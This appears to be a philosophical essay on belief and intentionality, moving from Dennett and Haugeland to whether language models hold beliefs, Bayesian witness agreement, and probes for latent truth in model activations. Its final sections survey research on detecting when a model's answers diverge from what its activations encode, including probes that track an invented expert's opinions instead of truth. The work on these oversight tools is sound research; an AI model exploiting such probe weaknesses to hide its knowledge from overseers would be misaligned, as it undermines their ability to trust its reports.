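If beliefs are patterns in what a person does, a person can't have just one belief. Dennett imagined implanting the belief that snow is white in someone who can't tell snow from bubble gum. The operation might get him to say "Snow is white" when asked. But if he would say the same of a wad of gum, and has no idea that snow is cold or falls from the sky, we have little reason to think he has a belief about snow. On the website Big Think, Dennett examines the idea that the brain stores beliefs as sentences by asking a similar question, whether a clever enough neurosurgeon could then wire in a false one.

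The example doesn't show which other beliefs the man needs. A woman who has always lived in the tropics can believe that snow is white without having seen any. But she knows that it is frozen water and isn't something people chew.

In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) gave another argument for the same conclusion. Fodor and Ernest Lepore had suggested that attributing beliefs could be useful even if people drew the obvious conclusion from what they believed only 87 per cent of the time. Dennett asked how anyone could find this out. Suppose that on an enormous true-or-false questionnaire, some people tick "true" for "It is raining" and for "If it is raining, the match is off", but "false" for "The match is off". They may believe the first two and have failed to draw the conclusion. But if they keep answering this way after someone has explained the sentences to them, that is the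 best possible evidence that they never understood the sentences, and so never believed them.

Fodor might hope to settle the question by finding the sentences in a "belief box" in the brain. Dennett replied that someone would first have to show that the box held beliefs and not, say, memorised sentences. This would mean checking whether its contents guided what the person did and concluded, which again requires assuming that the person is roughly rational.

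### Haugeland's objection about patterns

In "Pattern and Being", which appeared in the same collection as Dennett's 1993 essay, Haugeland accepted much of Dennett's view but thought it left something out. According to one participant in an online reading group, which Streetlight (2016) opened with *Reading for Feburary*, the main idea is that to recognise an object is to pick out a pattern that could fail to meet certain standards. The person who recognises it must understand those standards, at least tacitly, and be committed to them. Haugeland later illustrated these constitutive standards with rooks.

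Dennett's calculation begins with 900 dots that are already either black or white. On a real sheet of paper, some will be grey or smudged, and some marks may not be dots at all. Somebody has to decide what counts as a black dot before anyone can count bits. Another member of the reading group remarks that in a land of the blind only a raised dot would count. So the dots depend on recognition as much as the bars do. Haugeland thinks neither the smaller items nor the larger pattern comes first, because each makes sense only together with the other.

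Dennett faces a further difficulty, because his calculation treats a white dot in a black bar as an exception that takes a few extra bits to describe, not as a mistake. To call the dot a misprint, someone has to insist that the bars are how the picture ought to be. The copy editor in Dennett's own example can correct a sentence full of spelling errors because she holds it to the rules of English spelling. A compression program could store the same errors efficiently without treating any of them as wrong.

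The same goes for beliefs. When a prediction fails, the observer learns that the pattern has an exception, but the person has made an error only if there is something he ought to have believed. Dennett's method begins with what the agent ought to believe and want. Haugeland objects that predictive success alone doesn't explain where this "ought" comes from.

Dennett took Haugeland to be saying that norms are fundamentally social, and asked how social norms could have begun. He answered that people could learn to hold one another to standards only if they already avoided errors and kept track of the truth, whether they knew it or not. Natural selection must have produced those abilities first. He gave a similar answer to Haugeland's doubts about whether recognising things could consist in following rules. He suggested that algorithms might produce our ability to recognise faces even if there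 is no algorithm *for* recognising faces.

Haugeland had also objected that Dennett's favourite example, the chess computer, can't cheat, tip over the board or lose on purpose to cheer up a friend. Dennett granted that this makes its intentionality very thin. He said he had chosen chess computers because they existed, and that he could have used robots that gather firewood. The wood is solid, and no social institution makes it wood. Social norms apply only when the robots wander onto a neighbour's land.

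The robots are a better example, but they only partly answer the objection. Suppose one brings home a log made of painted concrete. Its owner will call this a mistake because she wants something to burn. If she had wanted garden ornaments, it would have been a success, just as the vending machine's response counted as correct in Panama. Dennett can say that natural selection sets the standard of success for animals, as the owner does for the robot. This explains how animals came to avoid errors, which they surely did before they could discuss them. It doesn't show that the ability to avoid errors is all it takes to be wrong about an object. In his 1998 essay, Haugeland came to deny that social norms were enough either, so Dennett's reply doesn't address Haugeland's later view.

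In his one large concession, Dennett regretted having neglected his distinction between beliefs, which people share with other animals, and what he called opinions, which are bets on the truth of sentences. A polar bear can deal with snow, but it couldn't think *that snow is white* in the way a person does. Dennett wasn't yet persuaded that animals without social norms have no objects in their world, but he wrote that he had "scarcely begun to answer" his critics on the point.

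### Does ChatGPT believe that Balzac was married in Berdychiv?

The intentional stance does not require a system to have any particular internal structure, so it is the approach under which a language model is most likely to count as having beliefs. Frankish chose it for that reason. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. In response to further questions, it said that Balzac had not been in Rome that day, that his bride had also been in Berdychiv, and that an admirer called Sally should go there to see where her favourite author was married.

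Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers by tracing electrical impulses through a network with billions of parameters. From the design stance, one could predict only that the answers would be suitable. To predict the answers themselves, he had to attribute to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. He could attribute millions of other beliefs in the same way. He admits that models also make things up, and in another trial the answer was Paris.

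Similarly, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, propose asking when it would be reasonable to attribute understanding to a model, instead of whether it "really" understands. They argue that people attribute understanding to one another because it lets them predict behaviour without knowing the mechanism behind it. They also reply to the objection that a model asked for the capital of the Netherlands only works out which word is likely to come next. Networks trained on that simple task, they note, come to represent grammatical structure and relations between meanings without being trained to do so.

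The answers about Balzac meet Bennett's unity condition better than the thermostat does. The questions and the wording of the answers vary, but the location of the wedding connects them. This seems to be the best argument for attributing the belief.

The stance also attributes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, but Frankish can't see what a language model needs, since it gains nothing by informing or warning anyone. He concludes that its only desire is to play what he calls the chat game, which means producing replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. He therefore considers a model "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", because it has a great many beliefs but only one desire. His argument concerns systems that only exchange text. If a system also edits files or books flights, an interpreter has more behaviour to explain and may need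 to attribute more desires to it.

A critic may object that the intentional stance works on language models only because it works on the people who wrote their training text. Suppose an actor improvises the part of a Victorian doctor. The audience can predict much of what he will say by assuming he believes that bad air causes cholera, but they find out that he doesn't believe this when he leaves the stage and drinks only boiled water. A defender can answer that the model has no offstage behaviour that shows different beliefs. That is true, but it leaves an interpreter with less evidence about the model than about the actor, and it isn't obvious that the lack of evidence should count in favour of attributing beliefs to the model.

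Frankish's own account raises a more serious difficulty. He considers whether the model's beliefs might be about sentences instead of about Balzac, so that it would believe "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a suitable thing to write. He suspects that this interpretation and the ordinary one would predict the model's answers equally well and are therefore only different ways of saying the same thing.

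Suppose, though, that every book places Balzac's wedding in Berdychiv, but it really took place in the next town. The model's belief is false if it is about Balzac, but true if it is only that the written evidence supports the sentence. The model would give the same answers in either case, so someone who only wants to predict them has no reason to prefer one interpretation. But where the wedding took place can make the model wrong only if its belief is about Balzac. Dennett could treat this as he treated "glug" and say there is no fact about which belief the model has.

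An interpreter usually has more evidence about what a person's beliefs are about. A biographer who believes that Balzac was married in Berdychiv may travel there, search the parish register, and change her mind when she finds no entry. Frankish notes that the chat game resembles the language games Sellars described, but lacks the steps from perception into language and from language into action. The biographer takes the first kind of step when she reads the register and the second when she travels to Berdychiv. These steps give an interpreter grounds for saying that her belief is about the wedding.

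## The scientist with a failing theory: why Haugeland thought computers lack commitment

A biographer who finds no entry for Balzac's wedding in the parish register could ignore this and keep believing what she did before. The register would still conflict with her belief, but she would learn nothing from it. Haugeland thought objects can show people to be wrong only because people don't always ignore such conflicts. In a 1979 essay, "Understanding Natural Language", he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He later developed this remark into an argument in "Authentic Intentionality" (2002) and, more briefly, in the 2006 interview with Pagondiotis.

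Haugeland's main example was science. He said that scientists, unlike astrologers, put their claims at risk. To do this, they need an experimental practice, with skilled people and good equipment, that can produce many different results, and laws that rule some of those results out. These correspond to the chess player's skills and standards. Pedersen explains in *Giving a Damn*, a review of a book of essays on his work, that Haugeland thought treating a statement as a law means requiring results to be compatible with it. When a result isn't compatible, the scientist's first impulse should be to find out what went wrong with the result.

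### Mercury and the missing planet

Mercury's orbit shows what this involves. It is an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. Newton's laws predict most of this movement from the pull of the other planets. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier compared the prediction with timings of Mercury's passages across the face of the Sun. He found that the perihelion was moving about 38 seconds of arc a century faster than predicted (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). The American astronomer Simon Newcomb later raised the figure to 43. In modern figures, the perihelion advances by 574 seconds a century against the stars, and the pull of the other planets accounts for 531.

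At 43 seconds a century, the perihelion would take three million years to gain a full circle, so an astronomer who didn't care could have ignored the discrepancy. Haugeland's term for caring whether theory and observation agree was "ordinary" responsibility. In his later writings, quoted in McManus's *Beholdenness to entities and the concept of ‘Dasein’*, a responsible scientist begins with "careful and persistent double-checking" of her procedures, and doubts her laws only if the checking turns up nothing. In Mercury's case, many observers had made the timings over a century and a half, so one person's carelessness could not explain the discrepancy.

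Le Verrier then looked for a repair that would leave Newton's laws alone. If Venus were at least a tenth heavier than astronomers thought, it would pull Mercury's perihelion round fast enough, but it would also disturb the Earth's motion in ways that nobody had observed. So he proposed unseen matter between Mercury and the Sun. He had good reason to try this, because in 1846 he had attributed irregularities in Uranus's motion to an unknown planet, and astronomers in Berlin had found Neptune close to where he told them to look. A country doctor soon reported a black dot crossing the Sun, and Le Verrier accepted it as a new planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, especially during eclipses, but never confirmed that it existed.

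### Giving up Newton

Haugeland thought scientists also needed a deeper kind of responsibility. He called it authenticity, a word he took from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Sometimes no repair resolves a conflict, and science enters what Kuhn called a crisis. Someone then has to face the possibility of "having to give the whole thing up".

In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. With an exponent of 2 + δ, the perihelion advances by about πδ radians in each orbit. Hall's value gives 0.104 seconds of arc per orbit, or 43 seconds over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century. But the same law would apply to the Moon, which circles the Earth about 1,337 times a century. Its orbit would turn by an extra 139 seconds in that time, and by 1903 Ernest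 Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled this out.

In 1915 Albert Einstein gave up Newton's law altogether. In his theory, the extra advance per orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)],

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the long axis of the orbit and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 43 seconds a century, and Einstein had not adjusted any number to get it. He told a friend that he had been beside himself with joy for days. That is a fair example of giving a damn.

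The story supports Haugeland's account of ordinary responsibility better than his account of authenticity. For 56 years most astronomers knew about the discrepancy and kept Newton's law. That wasn't irresponsible, since the same patience had led to the discovery of Neptune. Einstein wanted a new theory mainly because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which his own earlier work on relativity did not allow, rather than because of Mercury. Haugeland could accept all this, because he said only that science needs authentic responsibility "at least sometimes and in some people".

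Haugeland's description of what happens when a theory fails is harder to defend. He argued that because scientists rely on their theories to interpret what they observe, observations that overthrow a theory also undermine themselves. He compared this collapse to what Heidegger called death. McManus objects that it is then hard to see how those observations could lead anyone to a better theory. The case of Mercury supports his objection, since astronomers got the figure of 43 seconds by using Newton's theory to subtract the effects of the other planets, and Einstein treated that figure as something his own theory should explain.

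Haugeland himself wrote in 2007 that how the objects of Newton's physics are related to those of Einstein's is "a difficult and vexing problem". The problem is easier if standards can be false, as Jackman suggested. In that case, Newton and Einstein were both describing Mercury, and Newton's law was slightly wrong about it. Scientists would still need courage to give up a law, but giving it up would not have to invalidate the evidence against it.

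### From responsibility to thought

So far this is an account of good science. Haugeland wanted to use it to explain how anything can be about anything. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A thought is about an object only if the object can make the thought wrong.
2. An object can make a thought wrong only if findings about the object could conflict with standards that the thinker holds to.
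3. A thinker holds to a standard only if she would work to resolve such conflicts and, if everything else failed, would face giving the standard up.
4. So original intentionality, the kind that nothing else confers, depends on people who take both kinds of responsibility.

Haugeland called intentionality that meets this demand authentic. He used "ersatz" for the kind people attribute to a thing from Dennett's intentional stance, when the thing has no commitment to getting anything right. For example, a thermostat has only ersatz intentionality when someone says it thinks the room is cold. He classed computers and nonhuman animals with the thermostat. Ersatz intentionality differs from the derived intentionality of a sentence or a map, because a sentence or a map really is about something, while the thermostat's "belief" is only a manner of speaking. In the interview, Haugeland said cautiously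 that authentic intentionality was unique to human beings "so far as we know".

The argument doesn't seem to cover thoughts like Haugeland's own. The Moon's motion conflicted with Hall's law, but it is hard to think of a measurement that would conflict with "thought requires commitment". If a thought is only about something when a measurement could conflict with it, Haugeland's thesis isn't about anything. He could say that philosophers risk being wrong in some other way, but he would then need to explain how people think about thinking, which his example from physics doesn't do.

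### An assistant who doesn't care

Step 3 is the most doubtful part of the argument. Suppose an observatory in the 1860s pays an assistant to time Mercury's passage across the Sun. He finds astronomy dull and doesn't care what Mercury does. His clock is four seconds slow, so he writes down the wrong time and believes it. His belief is false even though he doesn't care whether it is.

Haugeland could use his remark about "some people" here too. The assistant can have thoughts about Mercury because he works among astronomers who do care. They will compare his timing with others and may discover that the clock is slow. This reply is sensible, but it requires the group to care rather than each thinker. Adams and Maher build on Haugeland's work in *Cognitive Spread*, and they set a similar requirement when they ask how a person and her equipment could think as one system. The system as a whole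 must take responsibility for what it says or represents, but the clock doesn't have to care.

But if the assistant can rely on his colleagues' commitment, perhaps a computer that processes the same timings can too. Haugeland would answer that the assistant could start caring tomorrow, which the computer could never do. That answer depends on whether Haugeland was right about what computers can do.

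The astrologer is another difficult case. She believes that contracts go badly when Mercury appears to move backwards across the sky, and she explains away every contract that goes well during that time. Haugeland was right that her claim deserves little credit, because she never lets anything count against it. But the claim is still about Mercury, even though it is false. If she had no thoughts about Mercury, astronomers could not disagree with her about it.

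These cases suggest that an individual can think about an object without caring whether she is right about it. Caring makes her likely to find out when she is wrong. A weaker version of step 3 may still be true, because if nobody had ever treated a mismatch between "Mercury" and the planet as something to correct, it isn't clear that the word would be about the planet. Toribio asks for less, since her "mindless misrepresentation", which she distinguishes from plain malfunction, requires no responsibility.

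### Dogs and infants

A dog watches its owner put a ball behind the left-hand chair. While the dog is out of the room, the owner moves the ball to the right-hand chair. The dog comes back, runs to the left-hand chair, finds nothing, and sniffs around until it finds the ball. On Haugeland's argument, the natural description, that the dog wrongly thought the ball was on the left, is only a useful way of talking.

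In an essay that Pedersen describes, Rouse credits animals with a little more. He says that other animals have a "narcissistic intentionality" because they deal with things only as good or bad for themselves, while people can also be open to what things are in their own right and let things change them. Rouse connects this with Haugeland's claim that love, not reason, distinguishes human beings from other animals. The contrast is real, since an astronomer can devote her life to a planet that will never do her any good. But the dog was still mistaken about where the ball was, even if it only wanted the ball to chew.

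Human infants are harder for Haugeland to exclude. In an experiment that the psychologists Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported in 2015, eleven-month-olds who had seen a toy seem to pass through a solid wall tended to bang it afterwards, and those who had seen it seem to hang in the air tended to drop it. So the infants responded to the particular expectation that had failed, in a way that could test it. This looks like a simple form of ordinary responsibility, although no infant could consider giving up a theory of solid objects. If it counts, caring about conflicts comes in degrees and begins well before science. If it doesn't, Haugeland has to say that infants have no thoughts about their toys until they learn to take responsibility.

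Allen (2001) argues that theories of intentionality are most useful to scientists when they leave open what kinds of things can have it. Researchers can use Haugeland's account in this way by asking whether an animal or machine notices when two of its findings conflict, whether it does anything about the conflict, and whether it ever changes its expectations as a result.

### Can a computer refuse?

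Haugeland said he was "quite confident" that computational machines could not take responsibility. His argument starts from the idea that a computer given a rule in a programming language will behave as the rule prescribes, while a person given a rule can choose not to follow it. One program can stop another from running, but Haugeland insisted that the machine itself "cannot refuse to execute whatever program has highest priority".

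Haugeland expected the reply that a person who refuses an order out of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule of her own. He called this "absurd, even vile". In his view, she is distinguishing what she ought to do from what others tell her to do, and deciding who she is.

Haugeland's argument is about the processor, but it should be about the whole system. Earlier in the same interview, he discussed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for answering Chinese messages. Searle concluded that a computer that follows such rules doesn't understand Chinese either. Haugeland replied that nobody had ever suggested that the part that follows the rules would understand; the hope was that the whole system would. He could have said the same about refusing. The processor can't refuse an instruction, but neither can a nerve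 cell refuse to fire when the right signals reach it, and a person can still refuse an order.

Trained networks make the difference between the program and the order easy to see. A language model runs on a program that multiplies and adds numbers, and the program contains no list of requests to carry out. Developers train many models to decline certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. When a model declines, the computer has still executed every step of its program. So Haugeland's premise is true of the computer, but it doesn't follow that the model must do whatever a user tells it to.

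Haugeland could answer that the developers trained the model to decline, so it is still doing what they made it do. This is a better argument, but it is about training rather than programs, and parents and teachers also shaped the conscience of the person who refuses an order. He would have to add that she can later decide her upbringing was wrong about something and act on that decision, even if she suffers for it. A language model can write a criticism of its training, but its training text contained many such criticisms by people, so the criticism is weak evidence that the model has decided anything.

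### Commitment as something a machine might have

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He contrasted reckoning, the calculation that computers do well, with judgement, which requires a commitment to the world that the calculation is about. Suppose a program learns to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but relies partly on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. That hospital treats the sickest patients, so the mark improves the program's score. A doctor who discovers this will distrust the program's results, because she wants to know about the patient's lungs. The program reckons well from either the mark or signs of disease in the lungs, and nothing in it treats the lungs as what matters. Smith thought the artificial intelligence of his time, including trained networks, could only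 reckon.

Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies Haugeland's 1979 essay to language models. He argues that caring and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible, and he criticises "additive" theories, which treat understanding as one more ability on top of those a system already has. On the opposing, "transformative" view, a creature that understands also perceives and speaks differently from one that doesn't. If that is right, developers could not make a model understand just by giving it a camera or a longer memory. But the assistant who doesn't care about Mercury seems to understand the instruction to time its passage, so Lemelin's view needs to explain whether every speaker must care or only some.

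In a related argument, Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, holds that only an agent with commitments it can answer for is morally responsible. To have such commitments, it must recognise its actions as its own and have thoughts that mean something to it, not just to those who interpret it. He argues that language models meet neither condition. They give different answers to the same question because they pick each piece of text partly at random, which he does not count as choosing.

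Keshet is right that choosing at random is not commitment, just as a die does not commit itself to the number it lands on. Developers can also set a model to always pick the likeliest continuation, which makes it no more or less committed. The rest of his case depends on how models learn. He says that sampling plays no part in training. That is true when a model learns to predict text, but not in later training where the model generates attempts by sampling and an algorithm reinforces those that pass a check. This doesn't show that the model commits itself to anything, but it does mean that its training involves more than imitating human text.

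Keshet says that commitment requires thoughts with a meaning of their own, while Haugeland says that such thoughts require commitment. Both may be right if commitment and meaningful thoughts develop together, as they may in a child. But someone who accepts both claims can't prove that a machine lacks commitment by simply assuming that it lacks such thoughts, or the reverse.

Functionalists think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, so they will ask why a machine could not play the role of Le Verrier. Suppose a machine runs an observatory and finds that Mercury is ahead of its predicted position. It checks its clock and asks another observatory for timings. It considers whether Venus is heavier than assumed, but rejects the idea because of the effect a heavier Venus would have on the Earth's orbit. It keeps working on the problem when its owners would prefer it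 to do something else, and after years of failure it begins to try other laws of gravity. Keshet replies to functionalists that a system's inputs and outputs could match a person's without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists also care about how a system works inside, so he has answered only the weakest form of their view.

Bennett Helm, in another of the essays that Pedersen describes, would add a condition. He imagines someone who makes up new rules for chess and claims to be right by those rules. Helm argues that people committed to the truth must answer to one another, so that nobody can escape criticism by claiming to live in a different "science world". If he is right, the observatory machine must take criticism from other astronomers seriously, and not just adjust its standards until its own results agree. A machine could meet this condition too, by withdrawing a claim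 when a colleague showed it a mistake and standing by a claim when the colleague's argument was bad.

Haugeland would probably say that the machine still doesn't give a damn, because it only does what a committed scientist would do. But he recognised commitment in scientists by how they deal with conflicts between theory and observation. If dealing with conflicts that way is enough, a machine could be committed, and we could check by watching its behaviour and studying how it works. If commitment requires something more, such as feeling or having a life that can go badly, Haugeland needed to explain why thinking about Mercury requires it.

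## Agreeing witnesses and a truth probe: what consistency can show

An astronomer who doubts her timing of Mercury may ask another observatory for its figure. If the two match, she has more reason to trust both. She can use probability theory to work out how much more, and the answer depends less on how closely the figures match than on how each was obtained.

### Five witnesses

*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten suspects, including Smith. Before anyone testifies, the probability that Smith did it is 0.1. Suppose five witnesses then name him, and each was twice as likely to name him if he did it as if he didn't.

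Let A be the claim that Smith did it and E₁ the first witness's report. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | E₁) = P(E₁ | A)P(A) / P(E₁).

Dividing this by the same formula for ¬A, the claim that Smith didn't do it, gives a rule for the odds:

P(A | E₁) / P(¬A | E₁) = [P(A) / P(¬A)] × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | ¬A)].

The odds start at 1 to 9. The first report doubles them to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or 0.18.

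Even when all five witnesses give the same testimony, the effect of the other four reports depends on where they come from. If the witnesses are independent, meaning that given whether Smith did it, one report doesn't change the probability of the next, then each report doubles the odds again. The probability rises to 0.31, 0.47, 0.64 and finally 32/41, or 0.78. If the other four only repeat what the first witness told them, they would say the same thing whether or not Smith did it, so their reports leave the odds unchanged and the probability stays at 0.18. If all five drew a name from a hat, even the first report is no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.1.

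Independent witnesses can be unreliable individually and still provide useful evidence when they agree. Suppose each witness names the culprit with probability 2/11 and each innocent suspect with probability 1/11. Each witness is wrong 82 per cent of the time, but if five of them name the same suspect, the probability that they are right is 0.78. C. I. Lewis made this point in 1946 about "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". He reasoned that false witnesses have many stories to choose from, so several of them are as unlikely to choose the same one as someone is to keep drawing the only white marble from a large number of marbles.

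Lewis also held that each report must have some credibility of its own. BonJour disagreed in his 1985 book, arguing that if independent witnesses agree closely enough, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth, even if no single report deserved any trust. Michael Huemer showed in 1997 that BonJour was wrong if independence has the meaning given above, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. A report that leaves the probability unchanged multiplies the odds by 1, and so does any number of such reports together.

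Hearing five witnesses name the same suspect gives a listener reason to suspect that they didn't draw the name from hats, but only if she wasn't already certain that they did. Draws from hats would produce such agreement only once in 10,000 times, which is why BonJour's view is tempting. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all the witnesses know who did it and tell the truth, and a 90 per cent chance that they all know and each names an innocent suspect at random. A single report naming Smith then leaves the probability that he did it at 0.1. Two such reports have a probability of 0.1 if Smith did it and 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 0.011, if he didn't. Together they multiply the odds that he did it by 9 and raise the probability to 0.5.

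So reports that provide no support individually can provide it together. The two reports in this example are not independent in Olsson's sense, because if Smith did it and one witness names him, the other is certain to name him too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis's weaker notion of independence allows cases where agreement creates support this way. But the agreement provides support here only because the witnesses may be telling the truth about what they know.

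### When the more coherent story is less likely

Perhaps coherence would be a better guide if we could measure it. Philosophers have proposed many measures, of which two simple ones are

C₁ = P(A and B) / P(A or B) and C₂ = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)].

C₁ measures how far two claims overlap, and C₂ measures how striking their agreement is. If two witnesses say that Smith did it, C₁ is 1 and C₂ is 10. If they say only that it was Smith, Jones or Brown, C₁ is still 1, but C₂ falls to 3.3 because they agree on something less specific.

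Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of claims is at least as probable as the other. They assumed that the witnesses reporting the claims are independent and somewhat reliable, and they compared sets with equally reliable witnesses and the same initial probability. To prove the result, they found two sets for which the witnesses' reliability determines which is more probable.

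Some invented figures show how this can happen. Three witnesses to a burglary each report a different detail, and so do three witnesses to an arson. Let r be how many times likelier a witness is to report a detail if it is true than if it is false, and let aᵢ be the initial probability that exactly i of the three details are false. Once all three witnesses have spoken, the probability that every detail is true is

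a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/r + a₂/r² + a₃/r³).

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | Probability all true if r = 2 | Probability all true if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 10% | 20% | 0% | 70% | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Arson | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.85 |

With weak witnesses, the burglary account is more likely to be true, because three false reports are a bigger coincidence than two. With good witnesses, the arson account is more likely to be true, because both coincidences are so unlikely that the most likely error is a single false detail, which is more common in the burglary. So if a measure ranks the burglary account as more coherent, the good witnesses provide a counterexample, and if it ranks the arson account higher, the weak witnesses do. Ranking them equally doesn't avoid the problem, since the two accounts are not equally probable with either kind of witness.

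Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 for two witnesses who agree completely. Some philosophers reply that the proofs hold too few other factors fixed. Others accept the proofs and look for a weaker link between coherence and truth. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, for example, higher coherence usually came with higher probability, on nearly all the coherence measures that philosophers take seriously. Incoherence is still a good reason to look again, because if two witnesses contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

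### A search for truth without labels

Training a language model to imitate human text can teach it to repeat people's mistakes. Its activations might still carry information about what is true, but training a probe to find it normally requires statements that people have labelled true or false. This is a problem for questions people can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, which uses consistency instead of labels. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and they expected few other features in a network to have this structure.

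The researchers start with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" They give the model one text, x⁺, that answers "Yes" and another, x⁻, that answers "No", and record the activations for each. The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of x⁺, and do the same with the "No" texts for x⁻. A linear probe then turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, p(x⁺) or p(x⁻), which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. An algorithm adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

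L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the other term penalises a lack of confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. But 0.1 and 0.9, which would mean that cats are not mammals, also give 0.01, because the formula does not take into account whether cats are mammals. When the researchers scored a probe, they tried both ways of reading its answers and kept the better one, so a useless probe would still score about 50 per cent.

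Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of the same questions. For the other five, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. So the activations still carried information about the right answers when the model answered wrongly.

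### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency couldn't explain this success. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question q, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h(q) be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Now set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The loss is

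[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0,

which is the lowest possible. A probe that counts letters therefore satisfies the condition as well as a probe that detects truth. The researchers also proved that, with a slightly corrected loss, any probe can be turned into one that gives whatever answers we like without changing its loss.

The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could count letters, or that training would produce one that did, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They used the method to classify film reviews as positive or not, adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The method's accuracy fell to 50 per cent. Many of the probes had learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed", some of them perfectly.

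Real prompts would not contain such words, so the researchers instead added the opinion of an invented expert called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the content of the review. In a third experiment, the task was to classify texts by topic, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in the random values their training started from.

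This is the isolation objection again, with Alice's opinions as the rival system. If she thinks a review is positive, she thinks it isn't negative, so her opinions are as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes in the film experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, rather than an opinion. On either explanation, the probes weren't detecting the review's actual sentiment. Probes trained with correct labels did well in all the experiments, so the information was there, but consistency did not pick it out.

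The original method may have worked for reasons other than consistency. Farquhar and colleagues got much the same answers from a standard statistical technique that ignores consistency and looks for the direction in which the activations vary most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, the final "Yes" or "No", and that the method then assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge. The paper tries to repair the method by removing other prominent features too. This may help with distractions such as the bananas, but someone has to know which features are distractions.

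### Four standards for belief

Training probes with labels also has problems. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on labelled statements about animals, cities and other subjects, following a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of a separate set of scientific facts correctly. When the researchers negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. They then added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

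Contrast-consistent search did no better on their statements, scoring 50 to 57 per cent. In the model's last layer, the probes gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. They met the consistency condition by detecting the negation, which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more logic would not solve the problem. Let B be the claim that most people believe x. By the laws of probability,

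P(x and B) + P(not-x or not-B) = 1.

So a probe for "true and widely believed" can be as consistent as a probe for "true".

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), by the same two philosophers, proposes four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. *Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right where the model should know the answer. *Coherence* requires it to treat negations, combinations and rewordings of a statement consistently. *Uniformity* requires the same method of reading it to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about plants. *Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when producing text.

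The 2023 paper illustrates the need for the last standard with an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. His nephew can forecast prices accurately by reversing the uncle's predictions, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares based on his own predictions. A probe might likewise extract accurate answers that are not the model's beliefs. Researchers test for use by changing the activations along the direction the probe found and checking whether the model's answers get worse, as Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did with true and false statements in 2023.

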